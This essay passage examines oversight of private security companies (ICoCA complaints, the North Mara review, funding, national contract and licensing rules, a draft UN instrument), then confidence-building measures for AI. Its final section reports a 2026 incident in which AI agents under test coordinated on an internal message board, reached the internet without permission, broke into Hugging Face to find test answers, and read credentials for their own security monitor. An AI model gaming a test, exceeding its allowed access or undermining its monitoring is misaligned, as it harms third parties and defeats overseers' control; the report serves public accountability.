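Next, staff check whether the facts could amount to a breach of the Code. They reject plainly unfounded complaints and purely contractual or personnel matters, such as pay disputes. The complaint about the shooting passes this test, but because the shooting may also be a crime, staff tell the parents which police force or prosecutor has jurisdiction, then stop work until the board decides whether to refer the case to the authorities. The procedure sets no deadline for that decision, so a complaint about a shooting can wait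 longer than one about a broken promise of training.

If the case continues, staff examine whether the company's own complaint procedure could give the parents a remedy, not whether the guard was right to fire. If they think it could, they have 30 days to tell the parents about their options, which may include returning to the company. These parents can answer that the company has already ignored them.

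If the board agrees that the company's procedure is inadequate, it can recommend changes. Within 60 days of receiving the complaint, the Association should also offer the parents its help in reaching a settlement, an outside mediator whom both sides accept, or information about other routes such as the courts. It can extend both time limits. Its staff must stay neutral and may not advise the parents.

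If the parents turn down all these offers, staff close the file. If they accept one, the board may decide the complaint has been dealt with and close the file even before the mediator has achieved anything. The Association's statistics may therefore list a complaint as "closed" when the family got nothing.

Mediation could still help this family. A company that needs its certificate for a large contract might well agree to pay for the boy's care years before a court would order it to. If it refuses, staff can refer any breach of the Code to the monitoring side. The board could then require the company to retrain its guards, and suspend it if it did not, but the boy's parents would still have to pay for his care.

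### The record so far

Each ICoCA annual report covers November to October. The 2024 figure comes from *Registering a Complaint*, ICoCA's page for people who want to use the complaints procedure.

| Period | Complaints received | Compliance concerns active at the end | Memberships terminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to October 2022 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| November 2022 to October 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
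| 2024 | 5 | – | – |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

In the last of these periods, the Association also refused nine complaints because they were not against private security companies. It counts 48 complaints from 2015 to 2024, so the total by October 2025 was at most 57.

ICoCA's categories for terminations and complaints are unreliable. Its *2021-2022 Annual Report* states that three companies lost their membership for failing to submit a self-assessment, but a table on the same page lists five terminations and none for that reason. Neither the text nor the table attributes any of the five to abuse by guards. By October 2023 the Association had counted 44 complaints, only 12 of them against member companies. Its complaints page now counts 48 and divides all of them into breaches and non-breaches of the Code under the label "Members Only".

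The procedure calls for a public register with the date of each complaint, the company's name, the alleged breach and how the case ended, unless the board decides otherwise. The complaints page gives only totals, so a reader can't tell which companies people complained about or whether any complainant obtained a remedy.

There were only nine complaints about 177 companies in a year, more likely because few people know that they can complain than because the guards behave well. In 2023 ICoCA was revising its complaints process to make it more accessible, and planned to advertise it only afterwards.

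The companies reported even less. No member company reported registering a complaint or incident in 2021–22 or 2022–23, although there were 108 members by October 2022 and 18% of their guards carried weapons. So many companies cannot plausibly have gone two years without even a car crash, which the Code requires them to investigate. Either they were not reporting incidents to the Association or it was not counting their reports. In 2024 companies reported five incidents, two of which involved the use of force. That is an improvement, but still very few for an industry that guards mines and convoys.

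### North Mara

Barrick Mining Corporation, a Canadian company, operates the North Mara gold mine in northern Tanzania. Intruders, some of them in organised gangs, regularly enter the site. Barrick uses private guards from SGA Tanzania, part of the certified SGA Security group, and Tanzanian police also guard the mine.

On 22 April 2024 six UN human rights experts and working groups issued a joint letter alleging human rights violations at the mine, including by SGA Tanzania. The Association later said the specific allegations against SGA were unclear. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania* (2024) linked police at the mine to at least six killings since February. Older allegations appear in Leigh Day's *Overview of Claims Against the London Bullion Market Association*. The British law firm represents the families of two Tanzanians and says police, private guards or both killed them. Barrick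 had settled two English lawsuits over the mine without admitting liability, as The Deep Dive's *Tensions Mount at Barrick Gold Subsidiary in Tanzania* reported.

The Association's staff interviewed civil society groups that knew the area, then visited the mine from 11 to 13 December 2024. There they spoke to guards, mine managers, police and community representatives, and went to a community meeting. ICoCA's *Due Diligence for Responsible Security in Tanzania* (2025) thanks Barrick, an observer in the Association, for hosting them. The published list of those consulted does not include relatives of people killed at the mine, though some may have been at the meeting. This review seems to have been the Association's first field-based one anywhere, although ICoCA's wording could also mean the first at this mine.

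ICoCA (2024) reported in a two-page public summary that it had found "no credible evidence" implicating SGA in human rights abuses. SGA's guards carried no weapons, not even batons, and had instructions to back off from confrontations. If intruders refused to leave or threatened violence, the guards called the police, who took over. No guards were injured in 2024.

What the reviewers learned about weapons counts strongly in SGA's favour, since guards without guns are unlikely to have shot anyone. But the review covered only private security and how it fitted into Barrick's wider arrangements, and its remit excluded any investigation of the police. Calling the police is part of the guards' job, so if the police sometimes kill the people they are called to remove, a guard's call can lead to a death. The reviewers also concluded that SGA's contract did not "directly and materially conflict"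 with human rights law, but that conclusion depends partly on how the police behave, which they had not investigated.

The Association has itself warned against this kind of separation, arguing at an event summarised by Leigh Day that companies often mistakenly treat public and private security in isolation. Another speaker, Merket of the research group IPIS, said companies have a "perverse incentive" to rely on the police so that they can distance themselves from allegations of abuse. The Association has no authority over Tanzania's police, who have never signed the Code, but it could still have asked what happens to intruders after SGA's guards call the police.

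SGA Tanzania, its parent company and Barrick received a more detailed report with recommendations. The public summary does not list the recommendations, so residents cannot check whether anyone has carried them out. ICoCA's documents are confidential under an agreement with Switzerland, which ICoCA considers a protection for its independence. The agreement may also make it harder for a bereaved family's lawyer to get the full report from ICoCA.

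The summary was optimistic given that the visit lasted only three days. It praised Barrick's work with local people and reported a "strong likelihood" that security incidents would keep falling if the present arrangements continued and the companies considered its recommendations. The Association agreed to return and document the companies' progress in more detail. In November 2025, it still described that second visit as something it had agreed to do.

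### Two million francs and ten employees

The Association spent about CHF 2.02 million in 2024 and took in CHF 1.76 million, according to the audited accounts it published with its 2025 annual report. It covered the difference from its reserve, which fell from CHF 501,853 to CHF 236,313. It had drawn even more from the reserve in 2023. Another deficit as large as 2024's would have emptied the reserve, and the Association cut its 2025 budget to CHF 1.89 million.

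Security companies' dues and joining fees brought in CHF 682,345, or 39% of revenue. Britain, Switzerland and the United States together supplied about 54%. The American contribution fell by almost half in 2024, to CHF 108,167. The 2025 report lists only Britain, Switzerland and the European Union as public funders that year.

These accounts suggest that the Association could afford to expel any single company, although critics often suspect that such bodies cannot. Its roughly 165 companies paid average annual dues of about CHF 4,000, and all the large companies together contributed about 6% of its revenue. But dues covered more than half of its staff costs, so it could hardly afford a policy that drove many companies out at once.

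It depends more heavily on governments, which are also customers of the industry. In 2025 British and American officials sat on the six-member committee for certification, monitoring and complaints, with two directors from industry and two from civil society. A complaint about the guards at a British embassy would be a hard test of this arrangement. However, the statutes require the board to have rules on conflicts of interest, including recusal.

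Lack of money limits the Association's reach more clearly than it limits its independence. In 2024 it had no more than ten full-time employees, and its member companies worked in over 100 countries and sea areas. It spent CHF 77,447 on travel, down from CHF 134,259 the year before and less than half what it spent on rent and office costs. If a visit like the one to North Mara costs CHF 8,000 in travel, the whole travel budget would pay for nine or ten a year, or one per company about every 17 years.

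Local groups can monitor companies more cheaply, and they can talk to people who live beside a mine without an invitation from its operator. In Nigeria, the Association trained civil society groups that monitored security companies in ten states during elections. In August 2025 the Association and seven partner organisations launched a project, partly funded by the European Union, to help groups in six countries document abuses and bring lawsuits.

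### Confidential correction or public sanctions

The best-known criticism of multistakeholder bodies comes from MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studied them for about ten years. Its 2020 report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, examined 40 international initiatives and concluded that they could be useful places for companies and their critics to talk and learn, but that nobody should rely on them to detect abuses, hold companies to account or provide victims with a remedy. People harmed by companies seldom had a role in running the initiatives.

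Much of this applies to the Association. It reserves no board seats for people who live near guarded sites, and its complaints process can end without anyone deciding whether the guard did wrong. ICoCA's *Case for Support* (2022), a fundraising paper, cites a UN working group that described the Association as one of the most robust initiatives of its type. That may be true even if MSI Integrity is right that initiatives of this type are weak.

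Many of the places where these companies operate lack working courts, so a court is the wrong standard for judging mediation there. Wallace (2017) considered victims' right to a remedy especially weak against security companies, and ICoCA's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) acknowledges that most victims get no suitable remedy. The paralysed boy's parents might have no alternative to mediation.

The case for confidential correction is that companies will admit problems only if they won't lose contracts by doing so. Expulsion also ends the Association's right to question a company, which can go on guarding the same compound for a client who doesn't care about membership. There is some evidence that quiet pressure works. In 2023, after talks with Association staff, several companies adopted policies on reporting incidents and preventing sexual exploitation, which they had previously lacked.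 ICoCA (2025) recorded that one company in Uganda had become much more open about reporting incidents. Companies themselves have asked for more frequent checks, since these make membership worth more to clients.

But most of these improvements are on paper, and the Association is the only source for them. Confidentiality also protects a company that promises to improve and then does nothing. The threat of expulsion gives companies a reason to take the private talks seriously, but it is hard to believe because the Association has apparently never expelled a company over the conduct of its guards. The Association should probably keep the self-assessments confidential but publish the corrective action its board has requested and whether the company took it. Companies could still admit problems early without a public penalty.

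The Association could test whether publicity makes companies less frank. It has said it will expand its public reporting on monitoring and complaints, and it can compare each company's self-assessments from year to year. If companies admit far fewer problems once it starts publishing outcomes, while local groups report as many abuses as before, the Association's defenders are right that publicity makes companies less frank. If the companies' answers stay about the same, secrecy has been protecting them without making them much more open with the Association.

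The Association could also show what happened to complainants by publishing, without names, how long each closed case took and what the complainant received. Researchers could ask people living near guarded sites whether they had heard of the complaints process, and could follow the companies that left in 2022 to see whether their guards' conduct got worse. With so few cases, none of this would support statistical conclusions, but 57 short case histories would show whether a complaint had ever led to payment for someone's medical care.

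## 2010–2026: contract rules, national licences and the draft UN instrument

The Association's harshest sanction is to end a company's membership. A government that hires guards can stop paying their employer, and the state where a company is based can forbid the work. The United States has used its power as a customer, and Switzerland its powers as both customer and home state, to give legal force to standards that companies had accepted voluntarily. Other governments consider this too little and have pressed since 2010 for binding international rules.

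### The Defense Department's clause

The US Department of Defense (DoD) sets its conditions for security contractors in a standard contract clause, *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023). The clause applies where American forces are conducting combat, peace or contingency operations abroad, and in other operations and exercises that officials have designated. It covers guarding people, buildings and property, and any other job that requires an employee to carry a weapon.

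In such an area the company must register its guards, weapons and armoured vehicles. It must report every shooting by its guards, every attack on them, and any injury or damage that its staff cause. It must also report incidents in which guards only believe that someone has shot at them, or in which they drive off a threat without firing, for instance with a flare. If the government investigates, the company must hand over what it knows and let investigators talk to the guards, who keep their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The contract thus requires much of what the Montreux Document only recommends.

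The company must also comply with one of the two management standards for security work on land, PSC.1 or ISO 18788. DoD (2016) accepted ISO 18788 as an alternative when it combined its rules for security contractors into a single clause. The clause does not mention the Code or the Association, and it requires compliance with a standard but not a certificate. A company could therefore satisfy its customer without joining the Association, and perhaps without hiring an auditor.

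Suppose a security company fails to report that one of its guards wounded a driver at a checkpoint. The official in charge of the contract can order the company to remove the guard and replace him at its own expense. The failure goes into the databases that officials consult before awarding later contracts. If the contract pays a bonus for good performance, the department can reduce the bonus, refuse it or demand it back, but none of the money goes to the driver. The government can also use its ordinary remedies, such as ending the contract.

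Contractors' performance ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often officials have used these penalties against security companies. A bad rating may well hurt a company more than a lost bonus, because it counts against the company in its next bid.

### The State Department and British policy

The State Department hires guards for American diplomats in dangerous places through its own Worldwide Protective Services contracts, which the Defense Department's clause does not cover. In August 2013, a month before the Association began work, the State Department announced that it expected to require bidders for the next round of these contracts to be members, provided that enough of the industry joined. It later made membership a requirement.

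This helps the Association more than the military's clause does, because a company that isn't a member cannot bid for the work. A condition on bidding also takes effect before anyone has broken a rule and leaves less to an official's discretion. The department's proviso about participation was sensible, because a rule that only one or two bidders could meet would have left the department dependent on them, as it had been on Blackwater.

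Britain has no licensing law for companies that sell armed security abroad. A 2002 government paper listed licensing among the options, but by 2010 ministers preferred to rely on industry standards and the government's influence as a customer. Ministers endorsed the PSC.1 standard in 2012, but British law does not require certification, so a British firm that guards an oilfield abroad without a certificate loses only the customers who ask for one.

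### How far customers explain who joined

Customers' demands explain much of the Association's membership. Its staff attributed recent growth mainly to tenders. Swiss embassies and other missions in unstable areas may hire only the Association's members. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA)'s *2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits this rule with persuading several companies to join, but does not say how many. Switzerland is a small customer, so even modest demand seems to bring in members where few local firms had joined before.

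The Swiss rule requires membership, which a company can hold as a transitional member before any auditor has visited. But the ministry's security staff also check, on their regular trips to missions, that guards have the training and equipment promised in the contract.

Customers' power explains which companies accepted scrutiny better than it explains why hundreds signed the Code before the Association existed. At that time, hardly any customer insisted on the Code.

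It also depends on the government being the customer. In June 2025 the State Department announced $30 million for the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, whose two American security companies did not belong to the Association. The department was funding the companies' customer instead of hiring guards itself, so the conditions in its protective contracts did not apply.

The American record suggests that when a main customer loses interest, others can replace it, provided they too want careful guards. American forces left Afghanistan in August 2021, which closed one of the industry's largest markets, yet the number of companies in the Association hardly changed between 2020 and late 2022. The Association began admitting affiliates during that period, so newcomers may have hidden the departure of firms that had lost American work. American funding for the Association has since shrunk, but tenders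 in Iraq and Somalia have kept membership growing.

A customer can also neglect its own rules without repealing them. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's clause still named the 2012 edition of PSC.1, although ASIS had published a new edition in 2022. The clause also keeps a contractor's duties in force even if the department fails to supervise the work, which protects the government's legal position but does little for people near a checkpoint.

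### Switzerland's duty to declare

A Swiss company has the same duties whoever its customers are. FDFA's *Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad*, in force since 2015, requires a company that intends to provide such services from Switzerland to notify the ministry in advance and join the Association. The ministry examines whether the work would conflict with Swiss security, neutrality, foreign policy or international law, and can prohibit it if so. Direct participation in hostilities is always illegal.

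Under the law, "security services" include guarding, running prisons, searching people, gathering private intelligence, training soldiers or police, and maintaining weapons systems. The law was passed partly because of Aegis, a company of armed guards, but it now deals largely with other kinds of business. In 2025, according to the FDFA, 21 companies declared 82 activities, of which eight involved protecting people and none involved guarding property. Much of the rest came from industrial companies that support armed forces and from investigation agencies.

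The ministry opened 66 reviews of declared activities between 2015 and 2019, but only 11 in the following six years. New rules that took effect in January 2021 exempted some support for armed forces from the duty to declare. These rules cannot explain the whole decline, because the number of reviews had already fallen from 26 in 2019 to three in 2020. Companies may have learned which activities the ministry would accept, or the ministry may have become more cautious. The annual report does not give a total for prohibitions since 2015. The ministry prohibited no activities in 2025, and its only review that year was still open at the end of December.

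The authorities have taken some action against people who ignore the act. After the ministry filed a complaint in 2023, the Attorney General's office penalised one person for breaching the duty to declare. Inspections in 2025 led to two more complaints, one of which also concerned possible direct participation in hostilities. Such cases are hard to find because the ministry has to discover work that someone chose not to report.

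### The Pilatus dispute

In 2019 the ministry used its power to prohibit against Pilatus, a Swiss company that makes the PC-21 military training aircraft and helps foreign air forces maintain it. On 26 June the ministry announced that it had reviewed this work in Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan (FDFA 2019). It treated the technical help, spare-parts management and fault repair as logistical support for armed forces. It banned Pilatus from providing these services in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which both belonged to the coalition that had intervened in Yemen's war in 2015, and reported the company to the Attorney General's office.

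Swissinfo reported that Pilatus called the decision "a slap in the face" and said it amounted to a future export ban. That claim is plausible, since few air forces would buy an aircraft that its maker is not allowed to repair. The company's chairman said it had done nothing illegal. The FDFA described the ban as "a legal – not a political – decision", which the company could challenge in court.

The company did so and won, as Swissinfo's *Pilatus can continue to work in Saudi Arabia and the UAE* reported. The court relied on an exception in Switzerland's *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013), which allows the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, to authorise an otherwise prohibited activity where "a manifest national interest clearly prevails". The exception does not cover direct participation in hostilities or services that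 would help someone commit serious human rights violations. The judges pointed out that Pilatus was one of the region's largest employers and part of the industrial base on which Swiss security relied. They held that the ministry should have considered such interests, and that by imposing the ban without referring the case to the Federal Council, it had made a political assessment that was not its responsibility.

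Under this reasoning, the act still covers the repair of military aircraft, but politicians decide when an important company is involved. Switzerland's *Ordinance of 24 June 2015 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2015) requires the foreign ministry to get the agreement of the economic affairs secretariat and the defence ministry before it prohibits anything, and to consult the intelligence service. Contested or politically important cases go to a higher level.

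A home state can thus find it hardest to use its licensing power against a company it values. Pilatus, with more than 2,000 employees, could argue that Switzerland's prosperity depended on it, an argument Aegis would have struggled to make about its Swiss office. The strength of Pilatus's argument had little to do with what its services made possible in Yemen.

### From a draft convention to an "instrument"

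Contracts and licences help only where a customer or a home state wants to use them. Wagner had no such customer or home state, and many of the states that want a treaty have companies like Wagner in mind.

By 2010 the UN's working group on mercenaries, a panel of independent experts, had a convention ready for governments to consider. Its *Draft of a possible Convention on Private Military and Security Companies* (2011) would have reserved a long list of tasks for states and set up an international committee to hear complaints. On 1 October 2010 the Human Rights Council voted by 32 to 12 to create an intergovernmental group to discuss the possibility of such rules (UN Human Rights Council, *Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group*, 2010). The United States and Britain voted against, Russia voted in favour and Switzerland abstained.

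That group met six times without producing a treaty. In 2017 the Council replaced it with another to work out the content of an international framework "without prejudging the nature thereof". This wording let governments that opposed a treaty negotiate over what one might contain. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Progress report on the third session of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2022), an early draft drew on the Montreux Document and the Code as well as the old convention. The group went through a revised fourth draft at its sixth session in April 2025.

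The text's legal form was still undecided. The UN Human Rights Council's *Progress report on the sixth session of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2025) uses "instrument" for the text and "article/paragraph" for each provision, because a treaty has articles and a declaration may not.

### What the draft contains

The revised fourth draft covers companies that a state owns in whole or in part. Tóth (2025), in *Current International Efforts to Regulate Private Military and Security Companies*, observed that the Montreux Document's definition does not mention them. He saw a contradiction in covering them, since a state that controls a company has not really handed a task to someone else, but he acknowledged that the wider definition reflects the rise of state-owned security companies. The wider definition seems better, because without it a government could escape the rules by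 buying shares in the company it hires.

Earlier drafts barred states from outsourcing "state functions". Governments disagreed about what these were, so the drafters replaced the term with a list of activities that states may not outsource under any circumstances, including combat, taking prisoners and interrogating detainees. If such a rule had bound the United States in 2003, it would have barred the government from hiring CACI's interrogators for Abu Ghraib.

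The American delegate opposed including any of these three activities, but noted that the new administration in Washington had not yet given further guidance. Cuba wanted to keep interrogation on the list. Britain suggested replacing the reference to combat with a ban on attacking an enemy. The wording matters to companies that escort convoys, because their guards may have to shoot back at insurgents. Switzerland pointed out that the draft barred states from outsourcing certain activities, but a mining company or a rebel group might still hire a firm to carry them out. The Swiss delegate wanted to forbid the companies from doing so for any client.

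States would also have to pass laws to regulate companies, including by registering and licensing them. To get a licence, a company would need policies on transparency and on compliance with national and international law. Tóth considered this approach promising, but he noted that some participants in the Montreux Document had never passed such laws. He doubted that governments would do better under another non-binding text.

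Article 10, on jurisdiction, caused some of the most difficult arguments. Its first paragraph appears to give a state's courts jurisdiction over companies based there and over their foreign staff and subcontractors. The American delegate questioned how far this went. But a rule limited to the home state's own citizens would not have covered the many third-country guards in Iraq.

The third paragraph would let a state act against a suspect who is merely present on its territory. In the earlier example, a guard from a company in state A shot two people in state C while working for state B. If he flew home through a fourth country, D, it could arrest and try him despite having no other connection with the case. The United States and Italy wanted to delete the paragraph, and the American delegate accepted presence as a sufficient ground only for crimes that any state may try. Britain reserved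 its position. The ICRC and TRIAL International, a Swiss organisation that helps victims of war crimes, opposed deletion. Several delegations said that the paragraph would need redrafting once states had agreed on the list of crimes in article 4, because the extent of D's powers would depend on that list.

That list also affects remedies. According to Tóth, the draft defines a victim as someone harmed, directly or indirectly, through acts or omissions that amount to international crimes. A prisoner tortured by a guard qualifies. The families in state C may not qualify if the guard fired in panic, and a child run over by a careless driver near a guarded mine probably does not. The definition draws attention to people whom earlier texts tended to neglect, but it leaves out many who need compensation.

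The fifth draft drew other criticisms. Mosidze (2026), in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, found that the draft switched between "weapons" and the narrower "conventional arms", and that it sometimes failed to mention companies' staff. He proposed that companies keep records of everything they do with weapons, and that states control the risk of those weapons reaching other users. He also wanted explicit rules for floating armouries, the ships on which guards store guns between anti-piracy jobs. Privacy International, in *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, asked for more attention to surveillance technology.

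### A treaty or a declaration?

Ghana told the sixth session that the African Group was committed to a legally binding text. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela also argued for binding rules. Pakistan's delegate said the Montreux Document's good practices and the Code achieve nothing unless governments apply them. Ecuador considered binding standards the only effective way to close legal gaps and protect people whom companies have harmed. Cuba opposed even a temporary non-binding text because it could give a false impression of progress and delay a treaty.

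Victims' organisations had more specific demands. TRIAL International, speaking also for the International Commission of Jurists, REDRESS and the Global Survivors Fund, called for criminal, civil and administrative liability for companies as well as individuals, and for a duty to prosecute or extradite people suspected of international crimes. A rule on corporate civil liability in American law might have made a great difference to the men who sued CACI.

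Britain argued that states should first reach consensus on a non-binding text, because a treaty with few ratifications would have little effect. The United States took a similar view and pointed out that declarations often lead to treaties. The UN's 1975 declaration against torture, for example, preceded the convention by nine years. France was open to the same sequence, and Switzerland considered a non-binding text that complemented the Montreux Document more realistic. Saudi Arabia and Turkey also preferred a non-binding text. Mexico feared that a special treaty could dilute duties that states and individuals already have under humanitarian and human rights law, and proposed deciding on the form after finishing the draft. The European Union's members reserved their position.

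Britain's warning about participation is well supported. A treaty on security companies could easily end up like the UN's mercenary convention, which neither Britain nor the United States has joined. Russia voted for the first negotiating group in 2010, but a vote to start talks commits a state to little. Saudi Arabia and Mexico also voted for the group, but by 2025 one preferred a non-binding text and the other had doubts about a treaty.

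Attendance supports the same conclusion. Forty-seven states took part in the sixth session, fewer than support the Montreux Document. Of the eight governments that belonged to the Association later that year, only Britain, Switzerland and the United States attended. The United Arab Emirates and Israel were absent.

Opponents of a treaty also worry that it would duplicate or weaken existing rules, but that objection applies at least as strongly to the non-binding UN text they prefer, because the Montreux Document and the Code are already non-binding for states. A new text would need to add something to them. It might, since the draft applies more widely than the Montreux Document and provides for cooperation between states. It might also attract governments that dislike the Swiss-led process, though it is unclear whether they would carry out a declaration. Iran, for example, rejected any reference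 to the Montreux Document because it said the document lacked legitimacy for UN negotiations.

The supporters' case for enforceability is weaker than it looks. A treaty would oblige its parties to pass laws, and other governments could hold them to that promise. But prosecutors would still have to find witnesses in a war zone, a president could still pardon those convicted, and states that stayed out would not be bound. Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that voluntary rules have had a long trial. Governments that described a non-binding text as the first step had already agreed one in 2008, the Montreux Document, more than sixteen years before the sixth session.

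The seventh session discussed the revised fifth draft from 27 to 30 April 2026, still under the formula that left the instrument's legal nature open. The Council had last renewed the group's mandate in October 2023, for three years, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 16 Texts* (2023), so negotiations beyond the autumn of 2026 required a new decision.

A treaty that kept the paragraph on presence could have some effect on individuals even if the main home states did not join. A guard from a country that had refused to join could face arrest while changing planes in a country that had joined. The company that employed him would be harder to take to court, unless it had an office or a bank account there and the treaty allowed a case against it.

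## 2020–2026: confidence-building measures for AI

The UN talks on security companies are about who is accountable for harm. Most international proposals on AI since 2020 have had the more modest aim of stopping one government from misreading what another's AI systems are doing. They call for confidence-building measures, and the early proposals dealt with armed forces.

### From armed forces to laboratories

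In 2020 Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney asked in the journal *Orbis* whether confidence-building measures could help with military uses of AI. One attraction was that governments can change or drop a voluntary measure more easily than a treaty. The following year Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, especially in the air and at sea. A defence ministry commands its own drones and ships, so it could report on them without asking a company first.

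Companies entered the discussion when OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, hosted a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues published the proceedings in August 2023 as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The 23 named authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They pointed out that most developers of foundation models are not governments, so laboratories would have to carry out some of the measures themselves. They left out cyber risks because they thought the subject deserved its own forum. Three years later, a cyber incident between two of the companies whose staff had contributed was the best test of their ideas.

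UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, raised the subject with governments. In a 2024 report, Puscas observed that states with opposite views on autonomous weapons all supported confidence-building measures, but for different reasons. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, warned that the measures must not replace a treaty, while Turkey wanted to give them priority. Governments had not yet discussed in any depth what the measures would be or who would take part. Puscas also wrote that the parties must develop the procedures jointly. None of the workshop's named authors worked for a Chinese institution, so the workshop's list could only be a starting point for talks with Beijing.

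In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) argued that private developers create uncertainty because they lead the field, which makes it hard for a government to judge how advanced another state is or whether a system is meant for civilian or military use. She recommended borrowing from the European Union's AI Act, including its involvement of companies and civil society and its investment in an oversight body that collects information. That makes sense because a law can require developers to provide information they could withhold under a voluntary measure.

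### The workshop's proposals

The workshop's participants wanted rival states to use government hotlines to establish who or what had caused an escalation. If the cause is a company's model, the officials on the line know only what the company has told them. Fear of blame may also keep them from talking. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary. One explanation that Shoker and colleagues cite is that Chinese officers try above all to avoid blame for a mistake. An engineer who has to report an escaped agent may also want to avoid blame. Another state can test whether a hotline is answered, but it needs its own intelligence to verify what it is told.

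Incident sharing depends more directly on companies, since their logs record what a model did. A developer would report accidents and near misses to a government or to a body like the existing cyber emergency response teams. The participants did not settle what counts as an incident, why a company would join, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries use anonymous data, trusted third parties and audits. The security industry's record is discouraging, though, because for two years running no member of ICoCA reported registering any complaints or incidents. Another state could compare a developer's report with what network operators on its own territory saw, but it could not detect an incident that never left the laboratory.

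A system card is a developer's description of a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The developer can publish it without giving anyone access to the model. For military models, the participants wanted cards to cover the risk that operators rely on the system too much, since this information would help outsiders interpret an accident. But a developer may not want to advertise weaknesses, and a state may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. Outsiders can seldom check a card's claims, because cards often describe a base model while the public gets a version with further safety training. A ministry that finds a card too revealing could publish more limited information, such as the names of the officials who must approve a worrying capability.

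Provenance tools address faked evidence, such as the March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. A developer can attach a signed record of an image's origin or hide a watermark in it, and a government can promise to label whatever it generates for diplomatic use. Any state with the right software can check a file for such a mark, which makes this measure easier to verify than most. However, a missing mark proves little, since ordinary image compression removes some watermarks. Forgers can also add marks to genuine pictures. Small developers may lack the money for these tools, larger ones may fear annoying customers, and some governments prefer material that nobody can trace to them.

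In a joint red-teaming exercise, people from several states or companies test the same model. The developer has to give them access, and their governments have to let them take part. NATO's cyber defence centre runs a comparable exercise for computer networks, which more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended in 2022. Foreign testers see the results for themselves instead of relying on the developer's system card. But they learn nothing about models the developer withholds, and both companies and governments have secrets to protect.

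Table-top exercises are less demanding. Officials and engineers talk through an imaginary crisis, and each side learns whom the other would call and where its procedures are slow. Participants do not have to disclose what a model can do, so the exercises cannot verify it. Even so, they can be hard to organise between states that distrust each other.

The participants also suggested that laboratories share tests and collections of requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. The laboratories hold this material and could exchange much of it without government involvement. A recipient can run the tests on its own models and on any rival models that are open to the public. American export rules restrict some of the relevant science, so many laboratories test only with information the rules do not cover, and their shared collections would probably omit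 some of the most dangerous questions. States that took part might get access to pooled data, but the participants doubted that this would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty.

Most of these measures require developers to hand something over, and the participants said they did not know what would persuade every state to take part. They also had not agreed on where the work should be based, with suggestions ranging from new offices in existing government agencies to an international institution. Incident sharing alone would need money and enough staff to check the reports. Security companies accepted scrutiny mainly when customers demanded it, and the proceedings describe no similar pressure on AI developers.

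### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, and about 700 joined the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

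The two companies learned of the break-in separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion over a weekend. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the intrusion to 11 July. OpenAI released its statement (2026) on 21 July. The table combines these accounts with Sabin's.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
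| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; on-call staff trace it to the agents and let the test continue | OpenAI's security responders |
| About 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Apparently neither company |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has stopped an attack by an AI agent and told law enforcement | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
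| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used four accounts on four other services | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the warnings of May and June | The public |

OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. But in a letter of 31 July, the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee cited a Reuters report that the company had not noticed the activity for a week, and asked for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

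The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also points out the five-day gap between the two announcements. During that time, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, or whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards removed or one that anyone can download. A foreign government that found the same intruder in its own networks that week would have had to decide whether a criminal gang, a rival state or a company's mistake was responsible.

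Once OpenAI knew where the attack had come from, one page would have been enough for a useful notice to other states. The notice could have stated that the agents came from a private company's test, that no government had ordered the attack, and whether any agents were still active. It could also have listed the outside services the agents had used, technical traces for defenders to look for, a contact at the company and the time of the next update. Details of software flaws would have had to wait until the flaws were repaired. OpenAI published much of this within days, so trade secrecy was not a serious obstacle.

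Other states could have checked such a notice against their own logs and asked Hugging Face, which had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They would have had good reason to want a second source, because on 19 July agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and read stored credentials, including some for the tool that monitored its security. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. These reviews made the company's account more credible but took longer than a diplomatic crisis would allow.

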